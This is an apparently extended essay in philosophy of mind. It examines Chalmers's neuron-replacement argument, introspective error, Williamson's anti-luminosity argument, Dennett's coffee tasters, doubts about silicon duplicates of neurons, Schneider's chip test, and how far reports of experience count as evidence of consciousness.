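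If so, people may be wrong about the world at the edge of their vision but largely right about their experience of it. Schwitzgebel's argument would still stand, because those who hold the sparse view would then be mistaken. But the dispute is about things people aren't attending to, and Chalmers already makes an exception for those. Nobody in the dispute doubts that someone attending to a throbbing headache can tell that the pain is more than a twinge.

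### Errors that nothing could correct

A reader named Pete raised a different objection under Schwitzgebel's post. In cases like change blindness, people miss something they could have noticed. Joe, by hypothesis, cannot notice that his colors have faded, and Pete found that far stranger than an ordinary oversight. Schwitzgebel replied that he didn't see why there couldn't be differences in experience that nobody could detect. He compared the switch in the dancing argument to a brain in a vat, because in each case someone has arranged for the usual ways of finding out to fail.

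Pete is right that the human cases differ from Joe's in this respect. The headset users saw the gray as soon as someone pointed it out, and a patient can learn about glaucoma from a field test. Even the patient with Anton's syndrome has evidence that could in principle change their mind. Nothing anyone did or said would give Joe reason to doubt that the uniforms look bright red to him.

However, researchers could never have found a case like Joe's without an experience meter. They discovered all these unnoticed changes through evidence that conflicted with what the person said, such as a mouse click in the wrong place or a light that a patient failed to see, and a functional duplicate would produce no such evidence. The way experience and ability seem to decline together in glaucoma also gives Chalmers little support, since doctors infer the loss of experience largely from the loss of ability.

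The studies suggest that people are too confident that they would notice a large change in what they see. Attentive adults can watch a floor turn from yellow to orange without realizing it, which most people would not have predicted. This weakens the case for dismissing Joe on the grounds that people always notice such changes. But the studies do not directly support the view that a change of material could alter experience while function stayed the same, because in all of them the signals, the person's abilities or the direction of attention also changed.

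The dispute over richness comes closest to involving an error that can't be corrected. Two people can agree about every result from the headset and still disagree about whether the surroundings looked colored before the change. Checking can't settle the disagreement, because it directs attention to the surroundings and may bring the color into experience. If the sparse view is true, many healthy people have been wrong all their lives about how much color they experience at any moment. Unlike Joe, they are still right about their experience of the red uniform they are looking at.

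## What slowness itself does to self-knowledge

In Chalmers's series the neurons are replaced one at a time, so the slow pace of the change might explain Joe's mistake. People overlook slow changes, as viewers in the laboratory overlooked a floor turning from yellow to orange, and perhaps someone could lose most of their experience in the same way. Whether this explanation works depends on what people miss when a change is slow.

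### Judging, noticing and comparing

Suppose a woman is reading by a window as evening falls. She can judge how bright the page looks now, notice the darkening as it happens, and compare the page with her memory of how it looked an hour ago.

Perceiving a change as it happens, telling from memory that something has changed, and judging its present state are different tasks, and a person can succeed at one and fail at another. Nobody sees the hour hand move, but anyone who remembers where it was at noon can tell at three o'clock that it has moved. Someone with no musical training can hear a siren rise but may not be able to name any of the notes. A reader with a very poor memory could judge the brightness of the page correctly all evening without learning that it had changed.

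Slowness makes change harder to notice, and it can make comparisons unreliable by giving memory time to change. But Joe is wrong about his present experience, since he feels a mild twinge and judges that his head hurts badly. Slowness helps explain this mistake only if it also interferes with judging present experience. A well-known argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson suggests that gradual change does set a narrow limit on such judgments.

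### A cold morning

In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson (2002; first published 2000) calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are, meaning that they will know it if they do what they can to find out. Pain and feeling cold are the usual candidates. Williamson argues that we have no "cognitive home", the term his earlier paper *Cognitive homelessness* uses for a realm in which nothing is hidden from us. The idea of such a home is tempting, and the paper notes that Descartes thought one's own mind was such a realm.

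A woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she thinks hard about whether she feels cold. Her answers go from a firm yes, through "it's hard to say", to a firm no, and she can't detect any change from one millisecond to the next. If dawn is at six, we can number the milliseconds from 0 to 21,600,000. Now consider four claims:

1. **Luminosity:** if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
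2. **Margin for error:** if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next moment.
3. She feels cold at moment 0.
4. She does not feel cold at moment 21,600,000.

They cannot all be true:

| Moment | Does she feel cold? | By claim 1 | By claim 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes, by claim 3 | she knows it | she feels cold at moment 1 |
| 1 | yes, from the row above | she knows it | she feels cold at moment 2 |
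| 2 | yes, from the row above | she knows it | she feels cold at moment 3 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 21,599,999 | yes, from the row above | she knows it | she feels cold at moment 21,600,000 |

The last entry contradicts claim 4. Claims 3 and 4 only describe the morning, so we must reject either luminosity or the margin for error, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

Williamson defends the margin for error on the ground that knowledge must be reliable. Suppose the woman knows at some moment that she feels cold. A millisecond later she is almost as confident, on almost the same basis. If she no longer felt cold by then, that confidence would be misplaced. Williamson thinks her earlier confidence, though correct, would then have been too unreliable for knowledge, because it was nearly identical to the misplaced confidence.

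The argument resembles the sorites about the heap of sand, but Williamson points out a difference. If we stipulate that a heap needs at least 10,000 grains, one premise of the sorites becomes plainly false, because removing a grain from a heap of exactly 10,000 leaves no heap. If we stipulate that the woman feels cold whenever a certain measurement of her body is above a certain value, she still can't tell to the millisecond when the measurement crosses that value. So it remains plausible that she doesn't know it is above the value when it is about to drop below.

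If the margin for error holds all morning, at one or more moments she feels cold without being in a position to know it. She might have no settled opinion at those moments, or a true belief that falls short of knowledge, so it doesn't follow that she believes she is warm. The argument also doesn't cast doubt on her knowledge at dawn.

### Replies and a defense

Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, agrees with Williamson that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, but thinks this requirement should apply to the state of believing rather than to the proposition believed. Suppose a man guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. That proposition could never have been false, yet his lucky guess isn't knowledge. Weatherson's explanation is that the part of the man's brain that holds this belief could easily have held the false belief that the answer was 338.

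Weatherson then imagines a Mr. Davis, in whom a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and the belief that he feels cold. When the feeling stops, so does the belief. A millisecond after his last cold moment, Mr. Davis has no false belief of this kind, so his last true one was safe, and the margin-for-error principle fails. Weatherson leaves open whether people actually work like this, and thinks few mental states could be beliefs in themselves. He also gives Mr. Davis separate, more flexible beliefs about his feelings, and allows that Williamson's argument may succeed against those.

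*Luminosity Regained* (Berker 2008) needs the weaker assumption that someone who thinks carefully about whether she feels cold believes it only while it is true. The woman would then never falsely believe that she feels cold. To defend the margin for error, Williamson could add that if she believes she feels cold at one moment, she believes it at the next. But that is a genuine sorites premise, since applying it repeatedly implies that she still believes it at noon.

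Williamson's own version relies on confidence, which can decline smoothly after belief has stopped. Berker answers with a case in which the woman's feeling of cold, measured in invented units called freezons, falls from 50 at dawn to −50 at noon. Her confidence that she feels cold falls with it, from 100 percent to 0. Suppose she counts as believing it above 80 percent and as feeling cold above 30 freezons, so that the belief and the feeling end at the same instant. By Williamson's standard, her last belief was unreliable, because a moment later she was still nearly 80 percent confident of something false. Berker finds this absurd. People still call a warning light reliable if it takes a fraction of a second to change color.

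Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, defends Williamson by pointing out that people who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in a very similar one. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles will be disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. Even if the woman happens to stop believing that she is cold at exactly the right moment, she could easily have gone on believing it slightly too long. Srinivasan thinks this is enough to keep her last true belief from being knowledge.

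This defense doesn't work if feeling and belief must always match, so for that case Srinivasan turns to confidence. She first points out that confidence can match a condition without being reliable. Henry's confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction of the glass that is full, so he is still 20 percent confident when it is only a fifth full. Henrietta is a better judge. As a full glass drains, her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, then rises sharply, reaching 80 percent, her threshold for belief, exactly when the glass is half empty. But an instant earlier she was 79 percent confident of a falsehood and had some tendency to act on it. Srinivasan concludes that Henrietta probably doesn't know at the halfway point that the glass is half empty, and that the same goes for someone who is only just cold. She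 grants that feelings could be luminous for creatures whose confidence dropped sharply at the border, but claims that we aren't such creatures.

Srinivasan's defense is persuasive to anyone who thinks self-knowledge has to meet the same standards as other knowledge. Some philosophers deny this, holding that it is a conceptual truth that people can know what they feel. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the case against luminosity is inconclusive for beliefs about one's own beliefs, even if it works for feelings. Joe might then know that he believes the red is vivid, even if that belief is false.

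Whoever is right, the argument does little to explain Joe. As Weatherson notes, it would show ignorance only in borderline cases. By noon the woman says firmly that she isn't cold, because her confidence that she was cold fell as the feeling faded. Joe is like someone who feels hot at noon and is still certain that she is freezing. Chalmers also claims only that people generally judge their experience correctly, which can be true even if a few of their correct judgments fall short of knowledge.

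The slow warming isn't essential. On Srinivasan's version, the woman's belief that she is cold isn't knowledge, because she could easily have held it in a very similar situation where it was false. Someone who woke up only just cold would have the same problem without any gradual change.

### The coffee tasters

Slowness does more damage to comparisons with the past. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) imagines two men, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to make sure that Maxwell House coffee tastes the same year after year. Both loved the coffee when they started but no longer like it. Chase says that it tastes the same as it did six years ago, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed, but that the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the machinery behind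 them. He notices no difference from one day to the next.

Either man could be wrong. Chase's standards might have stayed the same while the taste changed too gradually for him to notice. Sanborn's standards might have risen without his knowing it, so that he remembers the old coffee as better than it was. Dennett compares this to going back to a childhood classroom and finding the desks surprisingly small. If people remember sizes as multiples of some inner standard, and the standard grows as they do, the remembered desk grows too. Each taster might also be partly right, if both the taste and his standards changed somewhat.

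Introspection can't settle the matter, because each man can only compare the coffee's taste with the taste he remembers. A change in the taste and a change in his memory can produce the same result, just as a belt can feel tight because its wearer has gained weight or because the belt has shrunk.

Outside evidence could help. If Chase can't recognize a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, his claim to remember a taste for six years looks weak. If he does very well and knows a lot about styles of coffee, his claim to have become more sophisticated looks better. Damage in the nerves leading from Sanborn's tongue would support his account. Such tests work best when one thing has changed a lot and the other hardly at all, and less well when both have changed a little.

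Dennett adds a case in which surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. In time he adapts and passes every test as he did before the operation. Physiologists find that the adaptation happened in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him, but his memories have changed to match, so nothing seems odd. Or perhaps the comparison takes place before the experience arises, and sugar tastes sweet again. Chase can't tell which is true, and Dennett argues that no amount of physiology would settle it either.

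Dennett concludes that there are no qualia, by which he means properties of experience that are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known to the person who has them. He argues that if Chase has to consult a laboratory to find out whether his qualia have changed, Chase doesn't know them directly. Dennett does not deny that people have conscious experiences or that these have properties.

The coffee story shows only that Chase can't tell by introspection whether the coffee tastes as it did six years ago. He might still be able to judge how it tastes now. Parents who have lost last year's measurements may not know how much their child has grown, but they can still measure the child today. So someone who believes in qualia can accept that we don't know directly whether our qualia have changed, and still hold that we know directly what they are like now.

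Dennett anticipates this retreat and asks what point there is in claiming to know "how it is with me right now" if nothing follows from it. But something does follow, because if the coffee tastes unbearably bitter to Chase, he has a reason to put the cup down, whatever it tasted like six years ago.

His stronger argument is that the question about the past may have no clear answer. Chase's wife tells him that disliking a taste changes the experience, and beer drinkers often say that beer no longer tastes to them as it did on the first sip. If liking is part of how something tastes, Chase can't set aside his dislike and check whether the rest has stayed the same. This casts doubt on the idea of a taste that exists apart from every reaction to it. But not every question of this kind is unclear, since a person for whom sugar suddenly began to taste like salt would not be puzzled about whether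 anything had changed.

### Sixty points without a noticeable step

A calculation shows how a drifting memory can hide a large loss. Suppose a woman's red front door looks a little less vivid to her each day because the lenses of her eyes are clouding. Its vividness starts at 100 and falls by 0.2 points a day, and she can't notice a difference of less than 3 points. She will then never notice a change from one day to the next.

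If her memory of the original color stayed fixed, the difference would reach 3 points on day 15. But suppose that each time she looks at the door, her memory moves a tenth of the way toward what she has just seen:

| Day | How vivid the door looks | How vivid she remembers it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 94.0 | 95.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 2.0 |
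| 300 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |

The difference between the color she remembers and the color she sees levels off at 2 points, because by then both are fading at the same rate. She has lost 60 points, twenty times the smallest change she could notice, but whenever she compares the door with her memory of it, she finds that it looks much as it always has.

The pace of the fading matters. If the color faded by half a point a day, the difference would pass 3 points on day 9, but if it lost all 60 points overnight, she would notice as soon as she saw the door.

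Whether she is also wrong about her present experience on day 300 depends on what she means by calling the door vivid. She is right if she means that it is about as vivid as she is used to, but wrong if she means that it is vivid on a fixed scale. In the second case, she misjudges the present because the slow change has shifted the standard she judges by. Some of Joe's mistakes might be of this kind. But he also judges that two shirts held side by side look like different shades of red when they look the same to him. A shifting standard doesn't explain that mistake, because he can compare the shirts directly.

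She could discover her mistake from some stored records, such as test scores. If she could tell fifty shades of red apart in January and only twenty in November, something has happened to her color vision, whatever she remembers. A paint sample from the day she painted the door wouldn't help, because it would look faded to her too.

### Why speed makes no difference to Joe

Joe can tell apart exactly as many shades as the original person, and if he reads an old diary entry about how gorgeous the red uniforms looked, he will say that they still do. An ordinary person misses a slow change because they compare past and present poorly, and better evidence can correct the mistake. In the replacement series, however, every test gives the result it would have given if nothing had changed.

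The person would fail to report the change even if the replacement were fast. Suppose surgeons exchanged half the person's neurons for chips in one second, and the colors the person experienced went from vivid to tepid at once. The person would still remark on how bright the uniforms were, because the chips would function just as the neurons had. The subject in Chalmers's dancing qualia argument fails to report an instant switch for the same reason.

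| | Function changes, as in ordinary life | Function stays the same, as in the replacement series |
|---|---|---|
| Slow loss of experience | the person may miss it, but an old test score can reveal it | no report or test score changes |
| Abrupt loss of experience | the person usually notices | no report or test score changes |

Joe doesn't need to have lived through a change. The series is a row of systems, so an engineer could build the middle one from scratch, with the original person's apparent memories. This newly built Joe would make the same remarks about the uniforms as a patient who had reached that stage over three thousand years.

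Dennett mentions patients with brain damage who fail tests of color vision but never complain. Someone might say that such a patient's inner life faded so slowly that he never noticed. The slowness would partly explain why he didn't notice, since the failed tests show that he has lost an ability, and a sudden loss would probably have alarmed him. Slowness doesn't explain Joe's calm, because he passes every test and would have been just as calm after a sudden loss.

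Because Joe's functioning stays the same, so does what he says, and so do his judgments if they are functional states. Someone who denies that judgments are functional states could still argue that slowness matters. A patient like Searle's, whose thoughts are supposed to be able to change without any change in how his brain functions, might fail to notice a gradual loss but be horrified by an abrupt one, although he would sound equally cheerful in both cases. But this again raises the problem of how he could have a horrified thought when nothing in his brain is working differently.

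The small steps still matter to Chalmers's case against a sudden loss of qualia. But Joe's mistake needs an explanation that would apply even if he had just come into existence and had never gone through a gradual change.

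## Whether a replacement could be perfect, and whether the patient could test it

Every account of Joe's mistake so far assumes that someone could build Joe. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt this because they think no silicon chip could do everything a neuron does. If they are right, the members of the replacement series are not functional duplicates, and they might start to talk differently as the chips go in. Chalmers's argument would then lose the premise that makes Joe's error so strange. The patient would also have a chance to tell the surgeon that something is wrong, which perfect chips rule out.

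### What a neuron does besides fire

In 1991 engineers built a silicon circuit that responded to an electric current with much the same pattern of pulses as a neuron from the cortex. If all a neuron did was produce the right pulses, better versions of this circuit might one day replace neurons. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that neurons do much more than that.

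Some signals don't pass through synapses, the junctions where neurons usually exchange chemicals. Nitric oxide, for example, drifts freely through cell membranes. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses this example from Cao to show how hard it would be to engineer a replacement, since a chip would have to detect nitric oxide at an unfeasible number of places.

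Other signals also help keep the cell alive. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which neurons and glia also use to signal to each other. Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) on pulses that protect a neuron from a buildup of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such compounds to get rid of, but it would still have to send those pulses to its neighbors at the right moments, so it would need to track what the chemistry of the replaced neuron would have been.

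Even if a computer could in principle calculate all this, the laws of nature may not allow a chip to do it in real time and in about the space of a neuron. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, and the chip would have to simulate far more than that.

On this view, the brain's material can matter even if experience does not consist in it. Cao draws an analogy with color. The brain's grayish pink has nothing to do with how it works, but probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, a green duplicate would be naturally impossible, although nobody thinks that being green prevents thought.

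However, brains keep working despite a lot of change. A cup of coffee blocks some of the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical signal, and the drinker's experience of color doesn't fade. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, compares the patterns that matter in the brain to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes. If experience depends on large-scale patterns like these, a chip might not have to copy every molecule. Cao doubts that other materials could reproduce a whole brain's patterns, though she is more hopeful about copying narrow abilities.

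Researchers may be able to investigate part of this disagreement. Seth describes new methods for measuring whether the finer details of a system help predict what it will do next, once its large-scale state is known. Engineers design computers so that these details add nothing when the machine is working properly, but they may add a great deal in a brain.

### Metabolism and brain waves

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith notes that water molecules hit each larger molecule in a cell trillions of times a second, and that the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Living systems also change through their own activity, whereas engineers try to keep computers from changing except when a program calls for it. Godfrey-Smith concludes that a patient would function and behave more and more differently as silicon parts were added, so we don't have to think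 that the patient's experience would stay the same. He doesn't claim that the particular chemicals are essential. An artificial system might suffice if it reproduced the relevant living activity, but it would have to be very unlike a familiar computer.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, suggests that chips might also leave out the large-scale rhythms that nervous systems produce, such as the brain waves that doctors record from the scalp. These rhythms come largely from movements of charged particles that are too weak to make a neuron fire. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on the combination of these rhythms and the signals sent from cell to cell. A rhythm that many influences can disturb at once would help explain why an experience has so many parts, with what someone is looking at in the foreground and their mood and posture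 in the background.

Part of the evidence comes from a 2020 study in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, so that a fly's brain activity would reveal which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain and linked the reward to the smaller object. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and a faster rhythm that the fly's brain produces by itself became synchronized with that object's flicker.

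This connects the rhythm with attention, but attention isn't experience, and the flies can't report whether they feel anything. Ned Block raised another difficulty. If these rhythms mattered so much, the electric lights and other things around us that flicker at many frequencies should have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

If the rhythms influence when neurons fire, a replacement chip that doesn't contribute to them changes the brain's organization, and Chalmers never claimed that such a chip would preserve experience. If they influence nothing, a brain could lack them and still have the same organization, so anyone who thought they were necessary for experience would still have to explain Joe's error.

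Seth favors biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of the living material that supports it. His objections to the replacement series challenge the assumption that one can separate what a brain does from what it is, but he grants that they don't show a conscious silicon brain is impossible.

One of his examples shows that this can be difficult even in silicon. Adrian Thompson used a process modeled on evolution to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits relied on where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. An engineer who copied only the wiring diagram of such a circuit might produce one that didn't work.

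Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) raises a different doubt. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block distinguishes a brain's computations from the biological mechanisms that carry them out, and argues that theories of consciousness have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires those mechanisms. Block answers the possible objection that the mechanisms are just smaller-scale computations by arguing that, at a small enough scale, one reaches something that isn't computation.

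A pocket calculator's computations also depend on electric currents, but a mechanical calculator gets the same answer to 7 times 8 without them. Block therefore needs a reason to think that experience is more like digestion, which requires real chemicals, than like multiplication.

Cao's doubt implies that nobody could build Robot, while Block's implies that Robot might feel nothing even if somebody did build it. Joe might then be as wrong as Chalmers says.

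### Whether a close copy is enough

Chalmers can accept most of what Cao says, and she agrees that her argument is compatible with organizational invariance. That principle could be true even if nobody could build Robot. But it is much less interesting if it applies only to brains made of neurons, since the dispute began with whether silicon could replace them. Seth adds that it is hard to learn about the actual world by imagining things its laws probably forbid.

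Godfrey-Smith goes further and doubts that "perfect duplicate" has a clear meaning. Chalmers asks for an organization described finely enough to determine behavior, but behavior can also be described coarsely or finely. A person might lift an arm a millimeter higher than yesterday or answer a question a millisecond later. A chip probably couldn't match such details, and if a duplicate doesn't have to match them, somebody has to say which details count.

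Chalmers answers this in *The Conscious Mind*, in a passage Godfrey-Smith quotes. For our cognitive abilities, Chalmers writes, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing." Chance affects what neurons do, so their responses vary even without replacement, and a chip only has to give a response that the neuron might have given.

Suppose a neuron responds at a random time between 9 and 11 milliseconds after a signal arrives. A chip that always responds after 10.5 milliseconds does only what the neuron could have done.

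Godfrey-Smith replies that comparing single operations misses how differences add up. A hundred of these neurons in a row would take about 1,000 milliseconds to pass on a signal. Early and late responses would mostly cancel out, so the total would nearly always be within 15 milliseconds of that. A hundred of the chips would take 1,050 milliseconds, a delay that a chain of living neurons would almost never show, even though each chip stays within the neuron's range.

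An engineer could solve this problem by giving the chips the same average delay and random variation as the neurons. Matching the way neurons change would be harder. A neuron's past activity and chemical surroundings affect how it responds later, so a chip that was accurate on the day of the operation could be a poor match a year later. To stay accurate, the chip would have to learn as the neuron would have, which again involves many of the processes on Cao's list.

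But Chalmers's argument may not need the chips to match the neurons very closely. A Joe with slightly crude chips might react a twentieth of a second late and have different handwriting, but still reason well, sort shirts by color and sincerely judge that the uniforms are bright red. If he experiences a tepid pink, he is nearly as wrong as he would be with perfect chips, and a short delay doesn't explain the error.

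It therefore isn't enough for the critics to show that chips would make some difference. If the chips left Joe badly confused or unable to tell colors apart, his experience could fade along with his abilities, as it does when someone falls asleep. But if he stayed clear-headed and sure that the red was vivid while his experience faded, the critics would still have to explain how he could be wrong. Godfrey-Smith expects experience to change "first a little, then a lot", but he doesn't claim to have shown that a computer couldn't reproduce everything that matters.

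Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, agree that a silicon duplicate of a human brain is probably impossible, but they think this shows little about whether other materials can support experience. A system might have experiences quite unlike a human's without copying a human brain. This seems right, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to keep the experiences they already have.

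### What a complaint would show

With imperfect chips, the patient might complain, and the complaint alone wouldn't show whether a chip had changed the experience or only the report. Suppose that a surgeon replaces part of a woman's visual system, and she says that red looks washed out. The table compares the two explanations with the case that worries people who doubt silicon:

| What happened | How red looks to her | What she says | Can she still tell similar reds apart? |
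|---|---|---|---|
| The chip weakened the signals that carry color | duller | "Red looks washed out" | less well than before |
| The chip disturbed only how she judges or describes colors | as before | "Red looks washed out" | as well as before |
| The chip sent all the right signals, but silicon doesn't support experience | duller, or no way at all | "Red looks fine" | as well as before |

A color test could help the surgeon choose between the first two explanations, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because a patient might lose some of the vividness of red and still sort shirts by color.

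Her complaint also can't show that the material is to blame. If she says something new, the nerves that control her mouth have behaved differently, so the chip has changed how her brain functions. Someone who shares Block's view could say that the chip removed her experience of red, and that this loss caused the change in function. Chalmers could equally say that the chip changed the function, and that her experience changed as a result.

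It might help to compare her with a second patient, whose own neurons a drug has slowed to match the chip's delay. If both patients complain, the delay is probably responsible. If only the woman with the chip complains, the chip must differ from the slowed neurons in some other way that affects speech. Engineers could learn a lot from such comparisons, but each would lead them to another difference in function.

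### Schneider's chip test

In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider proposed using a patient's reports to find out whether chips can support consciousness. She thinks silicon chips can't match neurons at the finest scale, but leaves open whether they can at larger ones. She worries that silicon might process information well without supporting experience. Much of what the brain does is unconscious, and she thinks this includes the complicated work behind a practiced skill such as driving, so a silicon brain might do everything unconsciously.

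Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe the test in some detail. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The surgeon chooses a part of the brain that is smaller than anything the theories under consideration take to be the basis of consciousness.
2. The surgeon suppresses activity in that part, and a chip takes over its work.
3. The patient introspects, checking whether they are as conscious as before or whether some of their experience has gone.
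4. If nothing has gone, the surgeon moves on to the next part. If something has, the patient says so and the surgeon stops.

Schneider draws different conclusions from different results:

| Result | What she infers |
|---|---|
| The patient notices no loss, even when chips have replaced the whole brain | There is good reason to believe that these chips support consciousness |
| The patient notices a loss with one chip | That chip has failed, perhaps because of a fault in its design or wiring |
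| Patients keep noticing losses, however engineers change the chips | Silicon itself may be to blame |

She acknowledges that someone could build a chip to fool the patient, but she thinks this would be difficult and unlikely.

One advantage of the procedure is that nearly all of the brain that judges the result is still living at the beginning. If the surgeon can switch the chip on and off within seconds, the patient also doesn't have to rely on a memory that may have drifted over months. The surgeon could switch it without telling the patient when, to check that any complaints are caused by the chip and not by the patient's expectations.

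The weakness is that Schneider trusts a patient with one chip but not a patient whose brain is entirely silicon, though both may say that nothing has changed. Her reasons are that one small replacement is unlikely to eliminate consciousness, and that a gradual loss should give the patient time to notice it. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that gradual change can make errors easier, and that nobody has shown that the loss would begin while the patient's introspection could still detect it. This is another case of the audience problem, since people who doubt the word of a patient whose brain is entirely silicon have similar reasons to doubt a patient whose replacement is nearly complete.

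A chip could also fool the patient, as Schwitzgebel's silicon occipital lobe would fool Joe. Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that the engineers need not intend to deceive anyone, because a chip built only to reproduce a brain region's work would send the same signals as that region.

A good chip therefore passes the test whether or not it supports experience, and a bad one may fail only because it works badly. Schneider could reply that engineers won't know everything living tissue does. If an experience has effects of its own and the engineers overlook them, the rest of the brain might react to their absence and the patient might notice, so the test could detect a real loss. But if engineers then improved the chip until patients stopped complaining, nobody could tell whether the new version had restored the experience or only its effects.

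Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the test. Some theorists, including supporters of integrated information theory, think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not only on its outward behavior. A silicon brain installed all at once might produce the right behavior with a very different internal organization. Replacing one part at a time could reveal such differences, because each chip has to work with the living tissue around it. For these theorists, passing the test would be some evidence that the chips had preserved the right organization.

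### What people with implants can report

Many people already rely on electronics for one of their senses. A cochlear implant does the work of damaged sensory cells in the inner ear by turning sounds into electrical pulses and sending them to the auditory nerve through a row of electrodes. Adults who once had normal hearing often say that voices sound robotic or squeaky when the implant is first switched on. Over the following months, speech usually becomes easier to understand and many users say it sounds more natural, but music often remains disappointing.

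These reports are informative because other evidence supports them. A person who says that melodies sound blurred will often also have trouble recognizing melodies. A report that voices now sound natural is harder to interpret. The person's experience may have changed, or they may have become used to the implant and forgotten how voices used to sound, much as Dennett's coffee tasters might misremember the old taste. People with an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other can compare the two directly. Researchers can alter a recording played to the good ear until the person says it matches what they hear through the implant.

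None of this shows whether silicon can support experience. A cochlear implant replaces part of the ear, and the brain that receives its signals is still made of neurons. Someone who thinks hearing depends on living brain tissue would expect the implant to work, and so would Chalmers.

Cortical visual implants reach further into the brain, and their blind users report seeing light. But the electrodes stimulate living neurons rather than replace them. The reports suggest that people can have visual experiences without any signal from the eyes, which most theories of consciousness can accept.

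| Device | What it replaces or bypasses | What living tissue still does |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | sensory cells in the ear | carries the signals to the brain and processes them |
| Cortical visual implant | the eye and the optic nerve | processes the signals in the visual cortex and beyond |
| Chip in Schneider's test | a small part of the brain | everything done by the parts not yet replaced |

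A device would be relevant to the dispute only if it received signals from neurons in the brain, did the work of tissue that some theory connects with experience, and passed the results to other neurons. If a patient with such a device said that everything looked normal, people who doubt that silicon can support experience could still say that the patient was mistaken and said this only because the device had sent the right signals.

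Researchers might learn more from a less successful device. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex can respond correctly to some things they say they can't see. Suppose engineers replaced part of the visual cortex with a chip, and the patient could then sort shirts by color but insisted that they saw no colors. The chip might have failed to restore the experience, or it might have failed to pass on something the patient needed in order to judge that the experience was there. If researchers found what the chip had left out and supplied it, the patient might say that the colors had returned, but both explanations would still be possible.

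## What a report of experience is worth as evidence

If a patient with a chip in the visual cortex says that the colors have come back, most listeners will take this as evidence that they have. A report of an experience is evidence of the experience only if the person would be more likely to give the report when having the experience than when not having it. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is.

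### When a report changes nothing

Suppose someone puts the chance that Robot has experience at 0.3. Imagine 100 systems that seem equally doubtful, of which 30 have experience and 70 don't. All are functional duplicates of a person looking at a red uniform, so all 100 say "I see red". The report therefore doesn't help anyone work out whether a particular system has experience. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance stays at 0.3.

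Another example has 100 systems of a different kind, and 30 of them again have experience. This time 90 percent of those with experience say "I see red", and so do 30 percent of those without it, which makes 27 speakers with experience and 21 without. A system that says it therefore has a 27 in 48 chance of having experience, or about 0.56. The ratio is 3, because systems with experience are three times as likely to make the report as systems without it.

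The calculation is quicker with odds. A chance of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by a ratio of 3 gives 9 to 7, or a chance of 9 in 16.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of experience before the report | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

If someone's credence that Robot has experience is 0.3, hearing it praise the uniforms every day for a year gives them no reason to change that number, because a duplicate without experience would say the same things. Even when the likelihood ratio is above 1, asking the same system the same question again adds little evidence, because the answers aren't independent.

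Robot's words are still good evidence on other questions. If it calls one shirt "red" and another "green", a listener learns a lot about the shirts and the signals in Robot's chips.

### Why people's reports still count

Hardly anyone thinks human reports are useless, though a skeptic could argue that the ratio is 1 for people too. Chalmers's zombie twin says everything that Chalmers says, so Chalmers's words alone can't show anyone else that he isn't a zombie.

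One reason to trust other people's reports of experience is shared biology. Each person knows that their own brain comes with experience, and other people's brains contain the same kinds of cells and produce talk of pain in the same way. It would be strange if only one of them felt anything. Another person is therefore very likely to be conscious even before they say anything, and their report only has to show which experience they are having.

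Human reports of experience can serve as evidence because they vary. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an arrow appears on a screen for 14 milliseconds, followed by a second arrow. People see both if the gap between them is long enough, but say they saw only the second if the gap is very short. Yet they respond to the second arrow faster when the first pointed the same way, so their brains must have processed the first. Researchers can then compare brain activity when people say they saw the first arrow with brain activity when they say they didn't.

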